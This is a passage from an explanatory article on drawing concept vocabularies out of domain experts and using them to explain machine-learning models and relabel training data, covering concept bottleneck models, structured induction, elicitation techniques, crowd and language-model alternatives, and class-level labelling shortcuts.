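# Eliciting domain concepts from experts to explain machine-learning models and to relabel their data

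## What expert concepts are and why a model may need them

Expert concepts are the named properties that people trained in a field use to judge a case. A dermatologist examining a skin lesion may notice a "blue-white veil", a hazy bluish film over part of the lesion, or "irregular streaks" near its edge, and consider both when diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A fraud analyst may notice a "mismatched billing address" in a card payment. Researchers elicit, or draw out, these concepts from experts for two purposes. They use them to explain a trained model's behaviour in words the expert already knows, and to sort a model's training examples into named groups, so that people can relabel a whole group at once when the categories change.

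### From pixels to a diagnosis

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a lesion, and outputs one of a fixed set of categories, such as "melanoma" or "benign mole". It learns to do this from examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote down. People label many photographs with the right category, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with most of these training labels.

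A neural network, the kind of model behind most image classifiers, passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, called its activations. If a layer has *m* units, its activations for one photograph are a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's internal representation or "latent space". The last layer produces one score per category, and the network outputs the category with the highest score.

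The model's inputs and activations are not in the dermatologist's language. The input is a grid of brightness values, and a veil doesn't correspond to any single pixel. The activations are even harder to read. The fields of a card payment are easier to understand because they have names (amount, time, merchant code, postcode), but "mismatched billing address" is a relation between two fields rather than a field itself. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this gap with two vector spaces. *E<sub>m</sub>* has axes for the model's input features and activations, and *E<sub>h</sub>* has axes for the concepts people think with. An interpretation of the model is then a function *g* : *E<sub>m</sub>* → *E<sub>h</sub>* that translates from the first space to the second. The second space is partly a metaphor, because nobody has a list of its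 axes, and Kim and colleagues accept that any real *g* will leave some of the model unexplained and some human concepts uncovered.

Knowledge is also lost when experts only label data. A dermatologist who writes "melanoma" beside a photograph leaves no record of the veil or streaks that led to the diagnosis. *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* (Pinhanez, 2019) compares this to grinding beef to fit through a small tube and expecting a machine to turn it back into steak. Pinhanez expected deep learning to stall because it reduces knowledge to inputs and outputs, and it did not. But a model trained on labels alone can become very accurate and still leave no trace of the expert's reasons, because the labels never contained them.

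### Concepts and target classes

Here, a concept is a named property of an example that an expert can recognise and that is simpler than the decision it informs. The target class is the category the model should output. For example, "irregular streaks" is a concept that helps experts identify the target class "melanoma". A concept vocabulary is the full set of concepts that experts supply for one task. It may be a flat list or a hierarchy with broad concepts above narrow ones. A concept label records whether, or how strongly, one concept is present in one example.

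The same notion can be a concept for one model and the target class of another. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods for finding concepts inside neural networks, defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe and that people can attach to an input as an extra label. This definition also covers target classes such as "pedestrian", so Schwalbe adds that the interesting concepts are those the model does not output, such as heads and legs for a pedestrian detector. In a model built to find legs, "leg" would be the target class. Similarly, "melanoma" is the target class of a diagnostic model but could be a concept in a model that predicts which patients will need surgery.

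Concepts may be yes-or-no or graded. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses both. Its bird photographs came with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, for telling apart 200 species. Its knee x-rays came with ten graded concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists use directly to grade the severity of arthritis. A concept can help predict a class without causing it. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling is closely correlated with arthritis. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis, but a model given information about swelling would still predict arthritis better.

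The word "concept" can cause confusion because much work on labelling and on learning from examples uses it to mean the target class. Hunt, Marin and Stone's Concept Learning System of 1966, an early program that produced classification rules from examples, learned "concepts" in this sense. Researchers who study changing streams of data also mean the class when they speak of "concept drift".

Old labels can become a poor guide to new cases for two reasons that are easily confused. The first is that the incoming data changes. If a skin clinic buys a new camera or begins to see younger patients, its photographs will look different even though "melanoma" means the same thing, and new examples are needed. The second is that the expert's idea of the classes changes. A dermatologist who has labelled two hundred photographs may decide that the odd-looking moles she has been filing under "benign"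 deserve their own class, and the old examples then need new labels. Grouping by concept is meant to ease this second problem, class revision. Such changes are common, and Pinhanez lists among the known weaknesses of human labelling that people apply rules whose meaning varies widely over time.

### Explaining by pixels and explaining by concepts

The most common way to explain an image classifier is the saliency map, a picture laid over the input that shows which pixels mattered most. In its basic form the method takes the score *h<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) that the model gives to class *k* for image *x*, and computes for the pixel at position (*a*, *b*) the derivative

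∂*h<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) / ∂*x<sub>a,b</sub>*

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Large values show up as bright spots. Tables of data have an equivalent, a ranking of the input fields by importance; in logistic regression, a simple weighted sum turned into a probability, people often read the weights themselves that way.

A saliency map for a skin lesion may highlight the dark area in the middle. This shows the dermatologist where the model's score is sensitive, but not to what. It could be the colour, the texture, a veil over the area, or the boundary around it. A fraud analyst has a similar problem when "postcode" ranks as the most important feature, because the model could be detecting a mismatch with the billing address or simply treating one part of town as riskier.

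Kim and colleagues identify two limits of saliency maps. Each map covers a single picture, so anyone who wants to know how the model treats a whole class must look through many maps and form an overall impression. Users also cannot choose which concept to test. If the ears are brighter in the map of one cat photograph than in another, it remains unclear how much ears matter to the class "cat". Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which networks with randomised weights produced maps much like those of the trained network, which casts doubt on whether the maps show what the network has learned.

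A concept-level explanation starts from an expert's term and measures how the model uses it. For an animal classifier, the result may be a single number for how much "striped" matters to the prediction "zebra" across all the zebra pictures. For one patient, it may be a statement that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not detected a narrowed joint space. Schwalbe describes heat maps as local, because each applies to one input, and the link between a concept and the model's internal representation as global, because once established it applies across inputs.

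Saliency maps still have one advantage, because they need no vocabulary of concepts. If a lesion classifier has learned to rely on the ruler that a photographer laid beside the suspicious cases, a saliency map could highlight the ruler. An explanation in terms of veils and streaks can't include it unless somebody added "ruler" to the list of concepts, and a dermatologist asked how she recognises melanoma has no reason to mention rulers.

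### Why one vocabulary might serve both uses

Koh and colleagues' notation makes the connection between the two uses easy to see. Write *x* for the input, *c* for the list of its concept values and *y* for the target class. One function, *g*, takes the photograph to its concepts, and another, *f*, takes the concepts to the class:

*c* = *g*(*x*),  *y* = *f*(*c*)

Explanation mostly concerns *f*, the way the class depends on the concepts. If the clinic splits "benign mole" into "ordinary mole" and "atypical mole", *f* must change. Every concept label already on file remains true, because a lesion with irregular streaks still has them. If people have sorted the photographs by concept, they can decide which class each group now belongs to, which may take a few dozen decisions instead of thousands.

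The best early evidence that concepts learned from some classes can be used to recognise others comes from a study of animal pictures. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) tested whether a program could recognise an animal without having seen any training pictures of it. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and took from earlier psychological work a table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. The program learned to detect attributes from some kinds of animal and could then identify others from their attribute descriptions alone. Lampert and colleagues argue that this works because attributes such as shape and colour "transcend the specific learning task", so a new class needs a new description but no new training.

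That is encouraging for relabelling, but adding a new animal is a smaller change than moving the boundary between two classes that already look alike. Under the scheme *y* = *f*(*c*), two lesions with identical concept values get the same class, whatever *f* is. If the dermatologist's new boundary separates two such lesions, changing *f* can't reproduce it, and the vocabulary needs another concept. She may also start using the old concepts differently. Once an "atypical" class exists, for example, she may well become stricter about what counts as irregular. A concept can keep its meaning when the classes change, but this needs checking in each task.

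### From expert systems to concept bottlenecks

The idea of building experts' intermediate terms into a machine predates the networks it now helps to explain. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes PUFF, which interpreted lung-function tests with 55 if-then rules. The rules used intermediate terms to get from measurements to a diagnosis. One combined the severity of airway obstruction with the degree of "diffusion defect" and two readings of lung volume, and concluded that emphysema was likely. Feigenbaum wanted each rule to be meaningful to the specialist on its own. On 150 new cases, PUFF's readings agreed with the expert's between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be to count as agreement.

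Getting the rules was the hard part. PUFF took just under fifty hours of a lung physiologist's time, roughly an hour for each rule, plus weeks of the engineers' time. Feigenbaum called the acquisition of such knowledge "the bottleneck problem" and explained that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, argues that explaining how to read spectra is a separate skill from reading them, so a specialist hired to read them may be an amateur at explaining how. Experts are, however, good at producing telling examples, as they do when training apprentices.

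In Shapiro's method, structured induction, the expert first names the properties most relevant to the problem. Any property too complicated to program directly becomes a subproblem, which the expert splits again until every remaining property is simple enough to code. The expert then works back up, supplying examples for each subproblem. A program called ID3 derives a small decision tree from these examples, and the tree is named and used as a single property one level higher, so the result is effectively a concept hierarchy.

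The task was to determine whether White, to move, could win a chess endgame of king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion. This endgame has 209,718 legal positions. With the hierarchy, 61 examples were enough to produce a rule that classified every position correctly, whereas ID3 needed 175 without it. In a simpler endgame, 60 examples were enough with the hierarchy and 304 were needed without it. Shapiro also gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the hierarchy, 66 times, and the resulting trees classified 72 per cent of positions correctly on average, compared with about 62 per cent for always guessing "won".

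Some of that difference may come from ID3, as Shapiro concedes, since without the hierarchy the program had to handle 36 properties at once instead of a few at a time. But the comparison also favors the unstructured version, because those 36 properties came from the structured work, and Shapiro admits to having no idea how one would have found them otherwise. The named subproblems also made errors faster to fix. Each carried a line of English that the program printed as it ran. When a complete database of the endgame showed that a late version of the rule still got fifteen positions wrong, Shapiro used the printed commentary to fix all of them within two hours. Earlier errors of similar subtlety had taken about twenty times as long. Chess makes this work easier because a computer can look up the right answer for every position, whereas the best available check on a skin lesion is a biopsy.

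The attribute-based image classifiers of 2009, including that of Lampert and colleagues, brought named intermediate properties into computer vision. Neural networks trained directly from pixels to classes soon overtook them in accuracy. According to Koh and colleagues, this left a lasting impression that a model has to be less accurate if it works through human concepts.

Interest in concepts revived through work on explaining models. According to Schwalbe's history, researchers in 2017 matched single units of image networks to a fixed list of visual concepts. Kim and colleagues' work, first posted that year and published in 2018, introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a model's internal representation that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. In 2020 Koh and colleagues returned to the older design with modern networks and called it the concept bottleneck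 model. It first predicts the concepts, then computes the class from those predictions alone. Its accuracy came close to that of ordinary networks on the bird task and slightly exceeded it on the knee task.

Both lines of work originally needed people to collect or label examples of each concept. Models trained on images and text together have since removed much of that labour, because they can score any image against any phrase. However, *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) reports that a high score does not reliably mean that the image shows what the phrase describes. In its pictures of cats, "tail" scores high on close-ups of the face, where no tail is visible, because the underlying model conflates related concepts.

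## How concepts are drawn out of experts

Elicitation means getting experts to state the concepts they use. It needs a procedure because, as Feigenbaum and Shapiro found, specialists often can't explain their own judgements. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), a position paper from Microsoft Research, suggests that this is because people who label examples weigh many smaller properties without noticing and combine them into a label. Elicitation aims to identify those properties.

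### An elicitation from start to finish

Suppose a clinic wants a concept vocabulary for its photographs of skin lesions. A dermatologist can only comment on the photographs she sees, and forty chosen at random would mostly show ordinary moles. One remedy is to group similar cases and show her one from each group. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, did this with restaurant reviews. They turned each review into a list of word weights, with high weights for words frequent in that review and rare in the others. They then grouped the reviews with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, using one cluster for each review a person had time to read, and took the review nearest the centre of each cluster.

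Clustering can still group a rare kind of case with a common one, so it also helps to search the data deliberately. In an example from Simard and colleagues, someone teaching a model to recognise recipe pages searches for "source of proteins" and finds recipes for insects, which a random sample would probably miss.

The dermatologist then diagnoses each lesion and gives her reasons, while an interviewer writes down her words: "hazy blue", "a veil", "streaky on one side", "looks angry". Vague terms need a follow-up question, such as what would have to change for the lesion to stop looking angry.

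After forty cases, many of the collected terms will overlap, and somebody has to merge the synonyms. Software can propose merges, but the expert should approve them. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) collected thousands of free-text terms for parts of photographs. They corrected the spelling and converted each term to a word embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. They then clustered the terms and renamed each one after the term nearest its cluster's centre. This correctly merged "belly" with "stomach", but it also grouped a lobster's antenna with words about computer networks and merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb".

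Each surviving term needs a definition, with examples that have the property and examples that don't. Near misses are the most useful negatives. For "irregular streaks", a lesion with even streaks all the way round shows the concept's boundary better than a lesion with no streaks. Simard and colleagues also allow the answer "undecided", so an expert can put off a hard case while she is still working out the concept.

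The list must then work for new cases. Park and colleagues tested this on a small scale by checking three unseen reviews against the vocabularies of twelve people. The vocabulary could accommodate the review in 25 of the 36 pairings (69 per cent). A more demanding test is to look for two cases that the expert tells apart but that have the same description in the vocabulary.

The usual rule is to stop collecting concepts when new cases bring few new terms. Balayn and colleagues measured something close to this by comparing the concepts found in smaller samples of photographs with those found in a separate set of 400. They scored each concept's association with the model's output using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. Samples of 100 photographs were enough to find the concepts that scored above 0.4, and 300 were enough for nearly all those above 0.2. Concepts with weaker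 associations were often missing from the samples.

These figures come from tasks with only two or three everyday classes, and rare concepts can take much longer to appear. If 1 per cent of lesions show a sign, the chance that 100 randomly chosen photographs include no example of it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent.

### Interviews, card sorts and contrasts

The simplest technique is the interview. A dermatologist asked how she recognises melanoma will probably list the signs she learned in training, in the order she learned them. She may leave out anything she considers obvious or has no word for. Thinking aloud, in which she talks while working through a real case, also shows what she looks at and when. It works less well for snap judgements, because she has little to narrate.

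In card sorting, the expert sorts cards, each describing one case, into piles and then names the piles. This order lets her show a difference before she has found words for it. A single sort tends to miss properties that cut across the piles, so the interviewer may ask her to shuffle the cards and sort them again on another basis. Even repeated sorting won't reveal a property that all the cards share.

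The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s to study how people see one another, draws out concepts by having an expert compare three cases at a time. The interviewer shows the expert three lesions, for example, and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. The expert answers with a concept that has two ends, such as "streaks all round" and "streaks on one side", and then rates every other case on that scale. The interviewer repeats the process with another three cases. The result is a table with a row for each concept and a column for each case. Two nearly identical rows may be one concept under two names. A concept is missing if two cases have identical columns but different diagnoses.

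Comparing cases three at a time brings out distinctions that an expert might never mention unprompted. Some will be irrelevant to the decision, such as two of the lesions being on an arm. The number of possible triples also grows quickly, from 120 for ten cases to 9,880 for forty (*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 for *n* cases), so the interviewer has to choose which ones to use.

Experts have some knowledge that none of these methods will capture. An expert may sort cases into piles consistently but be unable to say what the cases in a pile have in common. The pile is still worth keeping, because the cases inside and outside it can serve as a provisional definition until someone names the concept. The expert can also edit a case until her judgement changes, which shows what mattered even if she cannot explain it. This is much easier with text than with photographs.

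### Ziva

Park and colleagues combined several of these techniques in Ziva, a tool for passing knowledge from experts to the data scientists who build text classifiers. They first interviewed four data scientists for 45 minutes each. The interviewees shared the complaint that experts have little time, and one got about an hour a week with them. One interviewee used the time to watch experts label documents line by line. Another, who worked on legal texts, found that the lawyers' explanations assumed too much background, and asked them instead to make the smallest change to a text that would alter its label. Two had received introductory lectures on the field's main concepts.

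In Ziva, a person sorts representative texts by topic, such as "food" or "service", and then divides each topic by description, such as "tasty" or "kind". Each resulting pair, such as "food is tasty", is a concept. The person then goes through the texts again and justifies each one's label. Park and colleagues designed five ways to justify a label and tested them on restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative, a subject on which most people count as experts.

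| Task | What the person does | Average time | Data scientists' score (maximum 35) | Positive / negative reviews found by a rule model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Highlights the words that justify the label | 39 s | 12.5 | 88.6% / 3.0% |
| Simplification | Cuts the text down to what justifies the label | 107 s | 17.5 | 6.9% / 3.0% |
| Perturbation | Edits the text until the label no longer fits | 107 s | 22.5 | 7.6% / 4.1% |
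| Concept bag of words | Highlights words and files them under a concept | 37 s | 22.5 | 21.9% / 10.2% |
| Concept annotation | Marks the words for the topic and for the description separately | 82 s | 30 | 24.5% / 11.2% |

Twelve people with little or no knowledge of machine learning took part in the laboratory study. On average, they spent just under fifteen minutes on the card sort and produced about four topics each. Each then tried two of the five tasks, so the times in the table are based on three to five people per task.

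Another 88 people, recruited online, each did one task on ten reviews. They used a vocabulary that two of the researchers had merged from five volunteers' sorts. Those who highlighted keywords felt more successful than those who simplified texts or annotated concepts, but they also reported more stress than people on any other task except simplification. Park and colleagues conclude that keyword highlighting is also more mentally demanding, but their test found no significant difference in mental demand among the tasks (*p* = 0.72).

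Seven data scientists with four to twenty years' experience then looked at the output and ranked the tasks. They liked concept annotation best because it showed them how each part of the subject appears in real sentences. Three said they would feed the concepts to a model as input features. Another suggestion was to use the concepts to spread labels to similar unlabelled texts. This would also address the main weakness of the output, which is that ten justified reviews are too few to train on.

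To test how much could be learned from ten reviews, Park and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based classifier from the output of each task and ran it on 2,000 new reviews. The keyword model found most of the positive reviews but, judging by its precision, also labeled about half of the negative ones positive. Park and colleagues rate the other four models higher because they treat the two classes more evenly, though this is partly because they found very little in either class. Comparing those four with each other is more useful. The two that drew on the elicited concepts found roughly three times as many reviews as the two that did not, mainly because the concept vocabulary supplied words and structure that the ten reviews alone did not contain.

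Ziva shows that untrained people can produce a usable vocabulary in 15 minutes. It is weaker evidence about specialists, because recognizing "delicious" as praise doesn't require tacit knowledge.

### Breaking a concept into simpler ones

Some elicited terms, such as "suspicious border", are almost as hard to judge as the diagnosis. Simard and colleagues address this with concept decomposition, which they define as "using simpler concepts to express more complex ones". The expert looks for a simpler question whose answer would make the hard one easier, and repeats this until each part is simple enough to teach. Simard and colleagues compare the process to Socrates' method of teaching through well-chosen questions, and it closely resembles Shapiro's structured induction.

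The running example is a classifier for web pages about gardening. A person may label pages about botanical gardens as gardening and later decide that they don't belong. If the person grouped those pages under a separate "botanical gardens" sub-concept from the beginning, they can relabel all of them with a single decision.

Decomposition can also make a class learnable for a simple model. Suppose a fraud analyst distrusts payments in which exactly one of two things is new: *A*, the customer, or *B*, the device. A new customer on a new device is ordinary, and so is an old customer on a familiar one. Logistic regression cannot represent this rule from *A* and *B* alone, whatever weights it gives them. With a third concept, "both are new", it can, because

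*A* + *B* − 2(*A* and *B*)

equals 1 when exactly one is new and 0 otherwise. The extra concept is easy to learn from *A* and *B*.

The evidence from Simard and colleagues is anecdotal. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris within a month, and nearly all were confident. A handful of machine-learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils in the same time. Simard and colleagues attribute the difference to the engineers' habit of breaking problems into parts, a skill that takes months to acquire. Shapiro's work on chess endgames is better evidence that decomposition helps. An expert new to the technique will probably need help, and two experts may split the same concept differently without either being wrong.

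### Interview, draft and review

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes software for robots that assess the injured after a disaster. The engineers had no training data, so they relied on three experts, each with more than ten years' field experience in emergency medicine. They interviewed the experts separately about which visible signs matter and how they relate, then used the answers to draft a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each sign to the signs that depend on it. The experts then checked the draft's logic, pointed out gaps and challenged its assumptions.

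The network needs a probability for each sign given the signs that point to it, its "parents". Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete picture of a casualty:

P(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>n</sub>*) = ∏ P(*X<sub>i</sub>* | parents of *X<sub>i</sub>*)

The engineers used a convention to convert the experts' verbal descriptions of links into probabilities. A strong link, such as a leg amputation "almost always" causing severe bleeding, received a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. Moderate links received 0.4 to 0.6, and weak links received a value near the sign's usual frequency. The engineers also used judgement, setting the probability that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7, between the moderate and strong ranges.

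Rusiecki and colleagues tested the system in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, on twenty casualties played by volunteers and mannequins. Each casualty had nine findings to report, 180 in all. The robots' separate sensor programs got 25 right, and adding the network raised this to 96. Most of the gain came from filling in findings that the sensor programs had left blank, often because a sensor failed. The sensor programs gave answers for only 55 findings, while the combined system gave 171. The share of these answers that were correct rose from 46 to 56 per cent. The experts' knowledge clearly helped the system infer findings the sensors missed, but the test included no comparison with a system that always guesses the most common answer, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the particular links the experts supplied.

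An expert can review a draft in less time than she would need to write one, but she may correct what is there without thinking of what is missing.

### Guidelines, records and ontologies

Some vocabularies already exist in writing. An ontology is a formal list of the things in a field and the relations between them, and researchers have built them for subjects such as payment fraud and skin lesions. Amara, Samuel and König-Ries (2024), in *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, made one for tomato diseases. They began with the questions it should help answer, such as which symptoms a given disease can cause, and then looked for existing ontologies to reuse. They took a scheme for classifying diseases and some of the abnormalities from a rice disease ontology that senior agronomists had assessed. It contained no tomato diseases,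 so they drew those from the descriptions that came with their image collection and from a reference work.

The finished ontology links each disease to colours, leaf shapes and symptoms. Bacterial spot, for example, has the symptom "bacterial spots on leaf" and the colour brown. This gives a developer with no knowledge of plants a reasonable list of concepts to test. But written sources tend to record the official signs of a disease in their typical form, and real leaves vary. Amara and colleagues had to allow for symptoms that change as the disease advances, because their photographs came from different stages. Written sources also leave out anything growers notice but never write down.

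Hospital records are another source. For ultrasound images of ovarian masses, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) derives 34 concepts, such as fluid in the abdomen and solid or cystic parts, from the clinical data stored with the images. Clinical experts advised on the final selection. For chest x-rays, it takes ten more concepts from radiologists' reports, using text patterns that recognize negations so that "no effusion" doesn't count as an effusion. The experts here edit a list instead of writing one, which saves effort but limits the concepts to what somebody chose to record.

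### Crowds, knowledge graphs and language models

Specialists are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Balayn and colleagues paid online workers, three per image, to name what they saw in the parts of a photograph that most affected a classifier's output. For pictures of sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish), the researchers compared the resulting concepts with their own. At the finest level of detail, 48 per cent of the crowd's concepts matched one of the researchers', and the crowd found 61 per cent of the researchers' concepts. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, as when the crowd wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish".

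Crowd workers sometimes knew more than the researchers. They distinguished the caudal fin from the dorsal fin, where the researchers had written only "fin". But the researchers were trained in the annotation task, not in fish biology, so this result does not show how crowds compare with experts. Few crowd workers would come up with the term "blue-white veil" to describe a skin lesion.

Balayn and colleagues used people because software in 2021 could not pick out the relevant parts of an image. It outlined an ambulance as a single object and labelled it a bus. Software can now pick out such parts. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) uses the Segment Anything Model, a general program for outlining objects, to find candidate concepts. It reports that, in studies with people, its explanations were clearer than those from earlier automatic methods. Outlining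 a part still does not supply the name a specialist would use for it.

A knowledge graph, a large network of linked terms, can supply names. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, used a hierarchy of about 1.9 million Wikipedia categories and a technique called concept induction. Given background knowledge *O*, a set of positive examples *P* and a set of negative examples *N*, the program looks for a concept *C* such that

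*O* ⊨ *C*(*p*) for every *p* in *P*, and *O* ⊭ *C*(*n*) for every *n* in *N*

The background knowledge implies that every positive example falls under *C* but does not imply that any negative example does. When no *C* fits exactly, the program returns the best approximations.

Widmer and colleagues tested the results on 45 pairs of scenes, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight photographs of each scene. Each pair had three lists: seven concepts from the program, a list from three human raters, and a "semi-random" list that the program made after the researchers shuffled the photographs. They showed 296 people two lists at a time and asked which better described what the first group of photographs had and the second lacked. People chose the human list over the program's list 87 per cent of the time, and chose the program's list over the semi-random list equally often.

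A second experiment measured how useful the lists were rather than which ones people preferred. A hundred people saw two groups of images that a classifier had sorted and decided which group a list described. For example, one group might be pictures the classifier had wrongly called kitchens, and the other pictures it had correctly rejected. People did better than chance with the program's lists, and better still with the human ones in all four kinds of comparison.

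Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, repeated the preference study with lists from GPT-4, then a leading language model. The 265 participants preferred the human list to GPT-4's 69 per cent of the time, and GPT-4's to the Wikipedia-based one 63 per cent of the time. GPT-4 beat the human raters on eight of the 45 pairs, including bakeries and supermarkets. But it did badly on beauty salons, where it proposed "public transport", apparently because the image tags included words like "tram" and "trolley car".

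That mistake points to an unfairness in the comparison. The human raters saw the photographs and their list pooled three people's work, while GPT-4 received only a list of tagged objects. Current models can look at photographs, so the 69 per cent is now mainly of historical interest. Neither study used specialists. The raters and judges were laypeople describing everyday scenes, and a list that convinces a layperson may leave out the one sign that a dermatologist relies on.

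The concepts people prefer may also be a poor match for the model they are meant to explain. Barua's *Concept Induction Using LLMs* reports a test of concepts against individual units of an image network. A concept passed if at least 80 per cent of the pictures found by searching for its name activated the unit. The Wikipedia-based method produced 19 distinct concepts that passed and GPT-4 produced 14, although people preferred GPT-4's concepts. GPT-4 was again at a disadvantage, because input limits meant it saw fewer of the negative examples.

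According to *CBX-Bench* (2026), recent concept bottleneck models increasingly rely on concepts that software has generated or discovered, and researchers have responded with measures of whether such concepts are meaningful and visible in the image. Direct comparisons with experts more often test the labels than the choice of concepts. One such comparison shows that a sensible concept can still have unreliable labels. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of a severe lung condition, a language model judged whether patients had related illnesses, and the researchers checked three of these concepts against expert labels. The model identified 96 per cent of pancreatitis cases, but only 24 per cent of the patients it flagged had the disease, which was present in under 3 per cent of the sample.

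### How fine, how many, and whose

Vocabularies can differ in their level of detail. Balayn and colleagues compared three levels for a fish classifier that they had deliberately biased towards relying on backgrounds. At the coarsest level, the strongest concepts were "lobster", "tench" and "shark", which are correct but almost uninformative for a developer. The middle level included "lobster claw" and "blue water", which was enough to show that the background mattered. The finest level separated a human face from a shirt in the pictures of tench, which anglers often hold up for the camera. They recommend the middle level for checking a model's general behaviour and the finest for correcting it. Eliciting finer concepts is safer if the expert has time, because they can always be combined into broader ones.

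Abstract terms are a related problem. In Widmer and colleagues' first experiment, the program tended to produce themes, while the human raters named objects. For the second, the researchers used published ratings of how concrete each word is to remove the program's most abstract terms.

Long lists of concepts also have drawbacks. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) describes a model whose prediction of "bedroom" was explained with 37 visual concepts. People can find so many overwhelming. Concepts also need to be simpler than the decision they inform, but some of the 37 were harder for a model to learn than "bedroom" itself. A clinic could keep a long vocabulary for sorting its photographs and show only a few concepts in each explanation.

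Experts will also propose different lists. Even for restaurant reviews, the twelve participants in Park and colleagues' study each listed only about four topics but produced ten in total. Everyone included food quality and customer service. Their overall agreement on which topics to include, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

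Widmer and colleagues settled differences between raters by counting. They took the concepts that all three raters had named, then those that two had named, and filled any remaining places at random from the rest. This is quick and fair to the raters, but a concept that only one of them named is kept only by chance, even though, among specialists, that person may be the only one who has seen the rare disease.

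When experts use different terms, it helps to find out how they disagree. Two dermatologists, for example, can each label the same fifty lesions with both terms. If the labels coincide, the terms are synonyms and either will do. If every lesion given one term is also given the other, but not the reverse, the first term is narrower and belongs beneath the second in a hierarchy. If the labels overlap only in part, the experts are probably seeing different things, and the vocabulary should keep both terms. Experts may also apply the same word to different lesions, which comparing their lists of terms would not reveal.

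## Attaching the concepts to data

Once experts have agreed on a vocabulary, someone has to record which concepts each example shows. These concept labels form a table with one row per example and one column per concept. For 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and 20 concepts, the table has 200,000 entries. At five seconds per entry, a dermatologist would need about 278 hours to fill it in.

Few projects can pay experts to label every case. Experts can instead map rules that an organisation already uses onto the concepts, or decide which input features indicate each concept and have a program apply those definitions. For images, a vision-language model, trained on pictures and text together, can propose labels for experts to check. These shortcuts cost much less but produce errors that a careful person looking at each case would rarely make.

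### Labelling case by case

In direct labelling, the expert looks at a lesion and marks each concept, such as "irregular streaks", as present or absent. A form that lists all twenty concepts makes her consider each one. A pick-list, where she ticks only what she notices, is faster, but an empty box can mean either that the concept is absent or that she never looked for it. The form also needs a "cannot tell" option, because a photograph may be blurred or may cut off the edge of the lesion. Without this option she has to guess, and her guesses can't be distinguished from the other labels in the data.

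A dermatologist who diagnoses melanoma before labelling the concepts may look harder for streaks and find them. Her concept labels then partly repeat the diagnosis, which makes the concepts seem more predictive than they are. Asking for the concepts first reduces this problem, though an experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at first glance. If several dermatologists share the work, they should first compare their labels on a common batch.

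### Labelling a class instead of its images

A tempting way to save work is to describe each class once and copy the description to all its examples. The best-known case is CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used for their concept bottleneck models. Crowd workers had described the individual photographs, with many mistakes. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the descriptions by taking a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of a species had the label "black wing", every photograph of that species received it. For concept *j* and any photograph *x* of species *y*, the label is therefore

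*c<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) = *m<sub>j</sub>*(*y*)

where *m<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) is the majority answer for the species. The photograph itself has no influence on the label beyond its single vote.

The vote removes random slips but adds other errors. For example, a bird photographed from behind still has the label "striped breast" if its species usually has one. To reproduce that label, a network has to recognise the species from the back and wings and infer what the breast would look like. It may then score well on "striped breast" without learning to detect stripes. If its explanation for this photograph includes a striped breast, that is wrong about what the network detected, but a test against the same copied labels will count it as correct.

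Copied labels also can't be used to split a class, such as a bird species into males and females, because every photograph in the class has the same labels. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red shoulder patch, while females are brown and streaked. If most of the photographs show males, the females also get the label "black" from the vote.

The same thing would happen in a clinic that marked "irregular streaks" on every melanoma because a textbook lists them as a sign. Class-level descriptions are fine for recognising a new class, as Lampert and colleagues did with animals, but they don't record what is visible in a particular image.

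### Turning fraud rules into concept labels

Companies that process payments often screen them with hand-written rules, each based on something an expert once found suspicious. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) at the fraud-detection company Feedzai used such rules to label payments in bulk. They called their system JOEL. In the online retail setting they studied, a payment first goes through the rules, and a model then gives it a risk score. The software accepts or rejects the clearest cases, and fraud analysts review the rest.

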